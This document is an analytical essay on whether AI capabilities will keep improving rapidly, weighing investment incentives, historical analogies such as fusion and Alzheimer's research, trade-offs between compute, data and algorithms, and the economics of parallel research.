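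In the third quarter, the two companies together had annualized sales of about $108 billion, roughly a ninth of what the nine cloud companies were investing. Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, or about thirteen years of sales at its third-quarter rate. Investors are therefore paying mostly for profits they expect later. Those expectations make the incentive very strong now, but it depends on investors' confidence, which could disappear quickly. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which uses Anthropic as its test case, concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

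### Four hard cases

If large rewards reliably produced quick progress, several famous projects would have gone better than they did.

Anyone who built a cheap fusion power station could sell electricity in one of the world's largest markets. Physicists have worked on the problem since the 1950s, but no fusion plant supplies commercial electricity. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. It was the first laboratory fusion experiment to release more energy than was delivered to the target, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to produce that light. The governments behind ITER, an experimental reactor in France, once hoped to switch it on in 2016, and in 2024 they moved the start of research to 2034.

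However, the reward was smaller for investors than for the world, because a profit that may be thirty years away is worth little today. According to the Fusion Industry Association, fusion companies had raised a little under $10 billion in total by mid-2025, about as much as Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter of 2026.

Supersonic passenger flight was a technical success but not a profitable one. Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic in about three and a half hours from the 1970s until 2003. Airlines had taken options on more than 70, but only 14 entered airline service. Concorde burned a lot of fuel per passenger, and many countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The US Congress stopped funding Boeing's larger rival in 1971. Engineers have known how to build a faster airliner for half a century, but today's airliners fly no faster than those of the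 1960s.

Alzheimer's disease is probably the clearest case of a problem that large financial incentives haven't solved. Tens of millions of people have it, and health systems in rich countries would pay heavily for a cure. Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues (2014) counted 413 clinical trials of 244 compounds between 2002 and 2012. Regulators approved only one, which treats symptoms, so the failure rate was 99.6 percent. Lecanemab, which the United States fully approved in 2023, slowed patients' decline by 27 percent over 18 months in its main trial. Companies responded to the incentive, but nobody understood the disease well enough to cure it.

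Self-driving cars are the closest comparison, since they depend on AI. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Elon Musk promised in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors gave up on its robotaxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. By the spring of 2025, Waymo was selling over 250,000 rides a week. The incentive did eventually produce a working service, but years later than Brin and Musk had predicted.

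These cases are not a fair sample, since each is famous for being a disappointment. Solar panels, gene sequencing and mobile phones would suggest the opposite. But the cases do show that progress can be slow for decades despite large rewards, so we can't infer a doubling every seven months from the size of AI's rewards alone.

### Earning money along the way

AI developers can sell a partial success, which fusion companies and most Alzheimer's researchers cannot do. A reactor that produces nine tenths of the power it consumes is worth nothing to an electricity company, and an Alzheimer's drug earns nothing until it has passed its last trial. A language model that gets a third of its tasks wrong can still save a programmer hours if the programmer checks the results. Every version since 2022 has brought in customers, whose payments help finance the next version and give investors evidence of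 progress.

AI developers also find out quickly whether an idea works. They can try a new training method on a small model in days and discard it the same week if it fails. A late-stage Alzheimer's trial, by contrast, typically treats patients for a year and a half and takes years to organise. In Acemoglu and Linn's equation, cheap tests raise δ, the number of advances per dollar.

Self-driving cars show the limits of these advantages. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so a car that drives well 99 percent of the time still needs a human driver. Customers did buy driver-assistance systems, but robotaxi companies spent billions before they could remove the driver. Some uses of AI agents also require high reliability. At 80 percent reliability, OpenAI's agents hardly improved between March and October. If the next large group of customers needs agents that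 can work unsupervised, developers may have to wait longer for revenue than they are used to. The proposition, however, requires only 50 percent success.

The most important difference is that AI research has been making progress. In 1970 nobody could point to a record of fusion plants doubling their output every few months, whereas METR has seven years of measurements showing that AI models handle steadily longer tasks. This record is what makes continued progress plausible. The incentive makes it very likely that people will keep trying as hard as they do now for at least the next year or two. Whether keeping the same pace will require ever larger efforts, and how long companies could afford them, depends on diminishing returns.

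### Rivals who copy

One objection to premise 1 is that AI leaders do not stay ahead for long. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The lag is longer in some areas, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimates it at six to seven months. Still, if a company spends billions on a model and competitors offer something similar within half a year, investors may wonder why they should finance the leader instead of waiting to fund a copy.

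Copying is easy to add to the equation. If copies end the leader's profits at an average rate of *c* times a year, the number of advances falls to

*n* = δπ − *r* − *c*

A lead of three months means *c* = 4. In the earlier example, where δπ was 2 and *r* was 0.1, the result is well below zero, so nobody would invest.

Companies are investing enormous sums, so copying must be doing much less damage than this. A model that matches last quarter's best scores does not take away all of the leader's customers. Many of them want the best model available now, and those who download a free one still have to pay for the computers to run it. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million, according to Nolan, who thinks that competitors' lower prices may be one reason. Over the same period, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion.

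People familiar with OpenAI's finances blamed its flat sales in the autumn on a disappointing launch of GPT-6.2, according to Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24. This also suggests that customers can tell the leading models apart and care about the differences. A company that falls behind can lose growth within weeks, which gives it a strong reason to keep improving its models.

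Economists have found that competition can both encourage and discourage innovation in other industries. *Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, found that innovation among British companies was highest at a middling level of competition. Firms that are level with their rivals innovate to get ahead. When competition becomes very fierce, firms that have fallen behind see too little profit in catching up. Frontier AI in 2026 looks more like a close race than a market in which nobody can make money, but that could change if the delay before competitors copy an advance shrank from months to weeks. Companies that copy would then suffer too, because they need a leader to follow.

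### Work that sells and work that can be checked

The other objection is that profit produces a great deal of research, but perhaps not the right kind. Vaccine makers responded to higher rewards with clinical trials, and Finkelstein judged the extra innovation socially wasteful for several of the diseases. AI companies have similar reasons to prefer work that pays soon. Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for the amount of text its models process, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and programming agents process a lot of text. Programming also suits reinforcement learning because its results are easy to check. Commercial demand and technical convenience therefore both push companies towards software.

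Companies have the most reason to improve the kind of ability that METR's checkable software and research tasks require, which helps the proposition. Evidence that companies seeking profit neglect other abilities would not show that METR's time horizons will stop doubling.

The critic has a better case against the broader claim that incentives will make AI better at everything. There is no automatic test of how well a model chooses a research question or judges a philosophical argument, and the models in METR's November exercises did poorly at that sort of work. Buyers would pay for good judgment, so the incentive exists, but companies lack a cheap way to tell when they have made progress. They already pay lawyers, doctors and scientists to write tasks and grade the answers, but an expert's hour costs far more than an automatic check, and experts often disagree. This kind of work therefore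 has a lower δ in the equation, and the same money will buy fewer advances.

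## Whether compute, data and algorithms can replace one another

A bigger budget mainly raises prices if chip factories are already running at full capacity, or if developers have already trained on most of the text people have written. Premise 3 of the argument is that AI can keep improving through progress on one input while another stalls. Whether this is true depends on how the inputs combine.

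Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, as oil can often replace butter in cooking. They are complements if each is useful only together with the other, like the frame and wheels of a bicycle. If compute, data and algorithms are substitutes, AI progress stops only when all three stall, but if they are complements, a stall in any one slows it.

Most inputs fall somewhere in between, and economists describe where with a number. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a producer who wants to keep costs down changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent:

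σ = (% change in *X*/*Y*) ÷ (% change in *p<sub>Y</sub>*/*p<sub>X</sub>*)

Here *X* and *Y* are the amounts of the two inputs and *p<sub>X</sub>* and *p<sub>Y</sub>* are their prices. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 10 percent relative to the price of chips. A laboratory will then use about 20 percent more chips per researcher if σ is 2, but only about 5 percent more if σ is 0.5. Inputs are called substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

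Economists often assume that σ stays the same however much of each input a producer uses. If the two inputs matter equally, output is then

*Q* = (½*X*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*Y*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose *X* stalls at 1 while *Y* grows from 1 to 100. With σ = 2, output rises about 30-fold and can keep rising. With σ = 0.5, output nearly doubles but cannot exceed 2, however large *Y* becomes. With σ = 1, the boundary between these cases, output rises tenfold and can keep rising, but it grows half as fast as it would if both inputs were growing.

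The proposition allows time horizons to grow at about half their 2026 pace, so the argument can still hold if progress slows somewhat. Whether it would hold if one input stalled depends on how much of the 2026 pace would remain, and for how long.

### Larger models in place of more text

Researchers have measured one of these trade-offs in detail. A developer with more compute can train a larger model, train on more text, or do both. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula to the models' loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text:

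*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments the model reads. The 1.69 is the loss even an ideal model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The middle term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the last term is that from its limited training text.

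The team used its results to train a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size the formula gives

*L* = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

If the developer has unlimited compute but no more text, even an infinitely large model removes only the middle term, which lowers the loss to about 1.85. This eliminates a third of the reducible loss (the part above 1.69). The rest remains until the developer finds more text or a better method.

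The same pattern holds for a smaller increase. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. If the developer uses ten times as much compute, the loss falls by about 0.045 when the whole increase goes into a larger model, and by about 0.072 when it is split evenly between model size and text. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, calculate that σ in this formula is about 0.76, so model size and text are complements, though far from perfect complements like bicycle frames and wheels.

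*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the formula, with its published constants, fitted them poorly. The original team had rounded its constants too much, and its fitting program had stopped too early. With the corrected constants, unlimited model size lowers the loss in the example from about 1.97 to 1.89, which removes about half of the reducible loss instead of a third.

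The practical advice to increase model size and training text together has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it. But the formula is unreliable for models much larger than those it was fitted to, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026). It also covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The example shows the form of the trade-off but does not describe today's models.

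The formula also takes the training method as given, and a better method might get more out of the same text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, with only 200 million tokens of text and no limit on compute. With standard methods, making models larger and training them repeatedly on the same text eventually made the results worse, because the models memorised the text instead of learning general patterns. The team fixed this by making the penalty that discourages memorising about 30 times as strong as usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. By their estimate, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two changes combined.

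Extra compute replaced data here only up to a point, because the loss levelled off at a floor that more compute could not lower. Kim and colleagues note that pre-training compute grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by 3 percent. If text and model size should grow in proportion, fourfold compute requires twice as much text each year. A one-time 5.17-fold saving in data would therefore cover the shortage for a little over two years.

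A shortage of data could also weaken the incentive to spend. Hao and Merrill model a company that chooses its model size and training data to maximise profit, and they simplify the Chinchilla formula by treating the two as perfect complements. When data runs out, the most profitable model size stops growing. Cheaper chips then lower the cost of training that model, but the company has no reason to spend the savings on a larger one. In this model, a failure of premise 3 would undermine premise 1, the claim that investment will continue. But the company has no competitors and can improve its models only by adding parameters and text or using them better, so the result probably exaggerates how quickly a real developer would cut back.

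### Algorithms that need more compute

Better algorithms replace compute almost by definition, so a developer who could not buy more compute might rely on better algorithms instead. This might not work if better algorithms pay off mainly when compute is growing.

An earlier study estimated that algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions accounted for this gain. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

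The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network. When the team tested the improvements together, it was 7.9 times as efficient.

The team then trained each design at several sizes to see whether the savings changed with scale. Most did not, but the savings from two changes grew with compute. One was the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The other was Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to earlier advice from OpenAI researchers, who had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models and much less into more text. Following the old advice did little harm to small models but wasted a growing share of the compute as models got larger.

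Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2023. They estimate that the switch to Transformers had by then contributed a factor of 352, the corrected balance a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two inventions that depend on scale account for 88 percent of it, measured logarithmically. For a developer limited to 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the total gain over the same period might be just 20-fold.

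If this is right, much of what people measure as algorithmic progress comes from using old inventions with more compute, and that part of the gain would have stopped growing if compute had. Without that growth in compute, researchers might also have more trouble finding the next Transformer, since an invention that helps mainly at large scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

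Gundlach and colleagues base their large totals on very small experiments. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that their training runs used at most about 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and fewer than 10<sup>17</sup> for LSTMs, but their results extend to 10<sup>23</sup>. He calls this a heroic extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. A small error in the slope of either trend would become a large error at 10<sup>23</sup>. The study also stopped at 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training, and did not test improvements in data.

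Ho still thinks the paper gives considerable support to the idea that savings grow with scale, though he doubts that it explains everything. Models improved a lot in the year before he wrote, even though the compute used to train them did not grow much. He thinks better data is a more likely reason for that improvement.

### Progress from better data

Ho credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for the importance of data. Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really data progress. Developers trained early language models on web pages that nobody had sorted carefully, but they now prepare their training data with great care and pay heavily for it. Surge AI, which supplies training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion, and Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions on data.

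Millidge's view helps explain a puzzle in Ho's estimate. If software progress made training ten times as efficient each year, the gain would have been about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs do not look different enough to account for that.

Patel and Han (2026) tested the claim directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They collected a published model design and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using different combinations of the two. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved the models as much as using 12 times as much compute, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much.

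The gains from newer training text and newer designs hardly depended on each other. Adding a fixed gain for the text to a fixed gain for the design explained 88 percent of the variation in the models' scores. This is good evidence for premise 3, since it suggests that a developer who ran out of new designs could still make progress with better data.

This evidence is limited, however. The largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, far fewer than leading models, and the test consisted mostly of easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They also think newer designs helped mainly by allowing much larger training runs without breakdowns, an effect that small experiments cannot show. And most of the newer collections select from the same archive of web pages, so this source of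 progress will eventually run out unless developers can create good text themselves.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) breaks down a roughly 600-fold fall in the cost of training a model to GPT-2's performance. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later a small open project called nanochat matched it for $73. The post suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. The split is a guess, although the total is measured. If the split is right, no single source accounts for most of the gain, and even if one of them had contributed nothing, training would still have become at least 75 times cheaper.

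### The forecast that text would run out

In 2022, Epoch AI forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026. The forecast offers a rare test of whether other inputs can replace data, because Epoch AI named the input and the date in advance.

The current version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) revises the date and projects that models will reach the limit of publicly available human writing between 2026 and 2032 if past trends continue. They would reach it slightly earlier if developers train small models on more text than is strictly efficient, as many do to make the finished model cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues listed three ways progress could continue despite the shortage: text generated by AI, learning from other kinds of data, and methods that need less data.

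*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, judges that limits on the quantity and quality of data were already reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs. In its assessment, progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good internet text, but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. METR's measurements also suggest that the pace held up. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months in 2026, the year when text was originally forecast to run out.

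Reinforcement learning helps with a data shortage because the model trains on its own attempts at a task. Developers need problems and a way to check solutions, but not a person to write out each solution. They use this method to train reasoning models to think before they answer. Ho and a colleague have estimated that the change to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although these models also cost much more to run.

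Sevilla correctly predicted in 2023 that researchers would get around a shortage of text. Their success is probably the best single piece of evidence for premise 3. It is not a full test, because text became scarce but didn't run out, and because developers were buying much more compute at the same time. Reinforcement learning uses a great deal of compute to generate attempts, so developers made up for scarce data partly by using more compute.

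Using more compute for reinforcement learning also has limits. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) warned that progress might slow once the compute used for reinforcement learning had caught up with the total available, since it could then grow no faster than the total. Eighteen months later, METR's figures showed no slowdown.

Reinforcement learning also helps less where a computer cannot check the answers. Forethought distinguishes a shortage of examples from a shortage of coverage, where no data exists for a skill. Programmers have published billions of lines of code, but few people have recorded how a good scientist decides which experiment to run. High-quality data could become scarcer too. Developers can now pay experts to demonstrate difficult work, but once models surpass the experts, better examples will have to come from another source. Forethought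 expects these problems to slow progress without stopping it. They matter less for the proposition, which concerns only software and research tasks with checkable answers, than for AI's ability in general.

### Researchers in place of chips

Developing new algorithms takes both researchers and the compute to test their ideas. If compute became scarce, a laboratory might hire more researchers to design better experiments, choose among them more carefully and learn more from small ones. But if ideas can be tested only in large, expensive training runs, the additional researchers would mostly be waiting for compute.

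Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine which of these is closer to the truth. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, wages rose steeply relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu examined how much the laboratories increased their compute per employee in response, which is what σ measures.

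They got opposite results from two measures of research compute. When they counted arithmetic operations, σ was 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes. When they counted the experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

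The results differ because the researchers use different prices for compute. Wages made up a shrinking share of what the laboratories spent. If the price is that of an arithmetic operation, which was falling fast, the laboratories were shifting towards the input that was getting cheaper, as one would expect if compute and labour were substitutes. If the price is that of a full-sized experiment, it was rising faster than wages, because the largest models were growing even faster than chips were getting cheaper. In that case, the laboratories were spending a growing share of their money on the input that was becoming more expensive, presumably because they could not do without it.

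Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-sized experiments the same for every laboratory in every year, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line between substitutes and complements, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

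Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) approaches the question from the other direction, by asking what a given σ would imply. Imagine that a laboratory gains an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers but no more chips. If researchers and compute are complements, the formula for *Q* gives a highest possible speed of software progress, (½)<sup>1/ρ</sup> times today's:

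| σ | ρ | Highest possible speed, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times |

Epoch AI suggested a value of about 0.7, which economists have estimated for workers and machines in American manufacturing. Forethought finds the resulting limit of 6 times today's pace implausibly low, because unlimited researchers could improve every part of the training process, cut off failing experiments early and learn more from small ones. Factories have no close equivalent to most of this. Forethought considers even a limit of about 30 somewhat implausible, so it guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. The guess is a judgment about a situation nobody has seen, informed by conversations with AI researchers.

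Forethought also argues against the idea that algorithmic progress requires full-sized experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the number of full-sized experiments that anyone could run has fallen sharply. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it does not seem to have.

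Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this reply. Measured progress could have stayed fast because developers kept using the Transformer at larger scales, even if new discoveries were becoming rarer. Forethought considered this possibility in its 2026 report and suggested that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. It said this slowdown could very plausibly prevent the runaway acceleration it was investigating.

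That debate is about whether software progress could become many times faster without more chips, but the proposition requires much less. Even the sixfold limit that Forethought rejects would leave plenty of room for time horizons to keep doubling every seven months, provided software progress does not slow for other reasons.

### If compute stopped growing

Developers have coped with scarce text, but nobody has yet seen how they would cope with a long halt in compute growth. A rough calculation can indicate how much such a halt would matter. Hao and Merrill use Epoch AI's estimates of fivefold annual growth in training compute and threefold annual software progress, which together make effective compute grow 15-fold a year. Ho's best guess for software progress is tenfold a year.

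Suppose that time horizons double whenever effective compute grows by a certain factor, and that these growth rates correspond to the 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months. If training compute then stopped growing altogether, the doubling time would lengthen as follows:

| Software progress before the halt | If it continues at the same rate | If it falls to half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | about 9 months | about 18 months |
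| 10-fold a year | about 6 months | about 12 months |

Here half the rate means that each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long. Only one of the four cases meets the seven-month standard, and it requires both the higher estimate of software progress and the assumption that a halt in compute would not affect that progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are even partly right, that assumption fails. More researchers, human or automated, could shorten these times, but the times would lengthen if new ideas became harder to find.

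The timing of a halt also matters, because the proposition concerns an average through the end of 2029. If the 2026 pace lasted until the middle of 2028, a halt after that would not change the result. A halt in 2027 could make the proposition false even if data and algorithms kept improving. A slowdown in which compute still doubled every year would affect the result much less. If tenfold software progress continued unchanged, the doubling time would be under five months, and with threefold progress it would be about five and a half months.

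## Whether many research groups working at once make success more likely

If compute stopped growing in 2027, rapid progress would depend mostly on researchers finding better methods. Supporters of the argument expect somebody to find them because so many groups are looking. In their view, money and talent go into research by many separate groups (premise 2), and whatever stops one line of work usually doesn't stop the others (premise 4).

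Research is distributed if many independent groups do it, parallel if the work happens at the same time, and diverse if it uses different methods. During the Second World War, the US government simultaneously paid for work on five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb, which was parallel and diverse research under a single authority. If twenty laboratories are all training larger versions of the same kind of model, their research is distributed and parallel but not diverse. Having many groups protects a field against one group's bankruptcy, bad management or mistakes, but only diversity protects it against a method that doesn't work.

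### Twenty groups and four methods

Suppose 20 groups are trying to solve a problem, and each has a 10 percent chance. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 88 percent.

Now suppose the groups use only four methods, with five groups to a method, and each method succeeds or fails as a whole. There are then really only four attempts, and the chance of a success is

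1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup> ≈ 34 percent.

In both cases, two groups succeed on average. But when the groups share methods, about two times in three none succeed, and otherwise at least five do.

Most real research lies between these cases, because a group can fail with a good method. Suppose each method has a 20 percent chance of being sound, and a group that uses a sound method has a 50 percent chance of making it work. Each group's overall chance is still 10 percent. With five groups on each of four methods, the chance of at least one success is about 58 percent. With all 20 groups on one method, it is just under 20 percent, and adding more groups could not raise it above 20 percent.

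### How many groups are at the frontier

Only a few companies build the most capable models. If five groups have the resources to test an idea properly, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 percent, compared with 88 percent for twenty groups. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews, researchers discussed compute as a possible limit in 11 conversations, and unequal access to it raised worries about market concentration.

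Research papers suggest a much more distributed field. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) found that the 15 most active companies contributed to about a quarter of the AI papers posted between 2015 and 2019 on arXiv, an online archive where researchers post work before peer review.

There are probably more separate attempts than companies, since one company can have several teams trying different things, but there are fewer attempts than papers. Outsiders can test many ideas on small models, but the inventions that Gundlach and colleagues found most valuable are mainly useful at large scale. A university group might think of the next such invention and still need a frontier company to find out how good it is.

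### What parallel work buys

The economist Richard Nelson made a classic case for parallel research while studying US Air Force projects at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), he recommended it most clearly for projects where planners want a large technical advance, don't know which design is best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system.

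*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through an example from Nelson's 1961 paper in which the Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months of development, while a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force tests its prototypes side by side and develops a good design if the tests reveal one.

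| Prototypes | Chance of at least one good design | Expected total cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |

A second prototype pays for itself, because it costs $10 million and saves an average of $12 million in later development. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes are best. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

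The result depends on the designs being independent. If two designs always turned out good or poor together, the second prototype would add $10 million to the cost and save no time.

Scherer adds the option of trying designs one after another, which Nelson left out. The Air Force could build one prototype, start a second only if the first was poor, and build no more than three. This costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. Parallel work therefore mainly saves time, and it makes more sense the more each month is worth. AI companies can lose growth within weeks of a disappointing launch, so they have good reason to pay for it. Nelson's condition that prototypes be cheap holds for experiments on small models but not for full-sized training runs.

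The atomic bomb project shows why planners might want several methods even when they have a favourite. According to Scherer, the ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 separation by centrifuge was among the most promising, but the engineers couldn't make it work, and the government cancelled the production plant within a year. The other four methods went into production. Lenfle (2011), in *The Strategy of Parallel Approaches in Projects with Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, uses the same project to discuss how managers can respond when they cannot foresee what will go wrong. They can learn by trial and error, or develop several solutions and choose between them once they know more.

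Variety within one method protects less against failure than variety across methods. In 1934 the chemical company DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon. All were polyamides, so if no polyamide had made a good fibre, all 81 attempts would have failed.

### When a problem can be divided

Parallel work also requires a problem that people can split up. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) calls this divisibility the problem's surface area. A problem with a large surface area has well-defined parts that different teams can solve at the same time, while one with a small surface area needs a series of theoretical breakthroughs, each dependent on the one before.

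Levin and Maas again use the atomic bomb as their example. In 1932 the US government could have spent 40 percent of national income on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what the parts of the problem were. By 1942 physicists knew, so money could speed up the work. Levin and Maas also argue that progress is less vulnerable to the failure of any one solution when a bottleneck has several possible solutions that teams can try in parallel.

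In 2020 they thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of thinking, probably needed more basic research before a huge engineering project could reach it. Part of their evidence was that no AI laboratory had an annual budget of even a few billion dollars. Anthropic now spends more than that in a quarter. They reasoned that a sudden rise in funding suggests a laboratory has found ways to use the money, though they added that companies and investors can be wrong about this. The steady lengthening of time horizons is better evidence that much AI work can now be done in parallel, at least for software tasks.

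### Why rivals choose similar projects

Competing groups may not spread out over the available methods. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) models two firms working on the same problem. Each firm chooses a project on a line from 0 to 1. The closer together the two projects are, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together. Projects far from the middle are unusual and cost more.

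If the firms' results have qualities *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, society's benefit is the higher of the two, max(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>), because people gain nothing from a worse way of making the same product or from hearing of a discovery twice. But each firm earns money only if its own result is the better one. This assumption simplifies how patents and new markets reward whoever comes first.

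For example, suppose two laboratories compete for one prize and split it if both succeed. The standard method has a 50 percent chance of working, and if it works for one laboratory it works for both. An unusual method has an independent 30 percent chance.

| Choice | Laboratory A's expected share | Laboratory B's expected share | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the standard method | 25% | 25% | 50% |
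| A switches to the unusual method | 22.5% | 42.5% | 65% |

Society would benefit if A switched, but A would lose, and most of the benefit would go to B. Both laboratories therefore stay with the standard method. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that, under their assumptions, the same problem leads competing firms to choose projects that are too similar. A firm that chooses a project less like its rival's makes it more likely that the rival succeeds when the firm fails, but the firm isn't paid for that benefit.

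In this model, society usually does well to support several projects when nobody knows which will work, unless one large project would be much cheaper than two small ones. Some duplication is normal when society tries several things, so simultaneous discoveries don't prove that research groups are too similar. The model also implies that rivals may spend too much on research and take too many risks, because they have so much to lose if another group wins the race.

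The proposition concerns the speed of progress, not its efficiency, so this kind of waste doesn't count against it. Overspending could even speed progress up. The excessive similarity is a problem for the proposition, because a field is more likely to stall all at once when its groups pursue similar approaches.

Rivals can also crowd into the same problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, start from a case with two researchers and two problems. Suppose that solving one problem is worth $150 million and solving the other is worth $100 million. One researcher working alone on either problem has a 50 percent chance of solving it, and two working on the same problem have a combined 75 percent chance. If both choose the $150 million problem, each can expect about $56 million, while one who switched could expect only $50 million. So both stay, although society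 would gain more on average if they split up ($125 million instead of $112.5 million).

In Hopenhayn and Squintani's full model, researchers solve the most rewarding problems too soon and the others too late. If AI companies crowd into programming in this way, it would hurt AI progress in general but lengthen METR's time horizons.

### Signs of a narrower field

Klinger and colleagues tried to find out whether AI research had become less diverse. They collected 1.84 million arXiv papers posted up to August 2020, picked out those about AI, and used a program to sort the words in their abstracts into several hundred topics. They counted a field as diverse if its papers were spread evenly over many topics that rarely appeared together.

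On two of their three measures, diversity rose sharply after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. On the third, it levelled off earlier. Papers with company authors were less diverse on every measure and concentrated on deep learning, which uses large neural networks trained on a great deal of data. The narrowest organisations included the universities MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for single organisations are uncertain.

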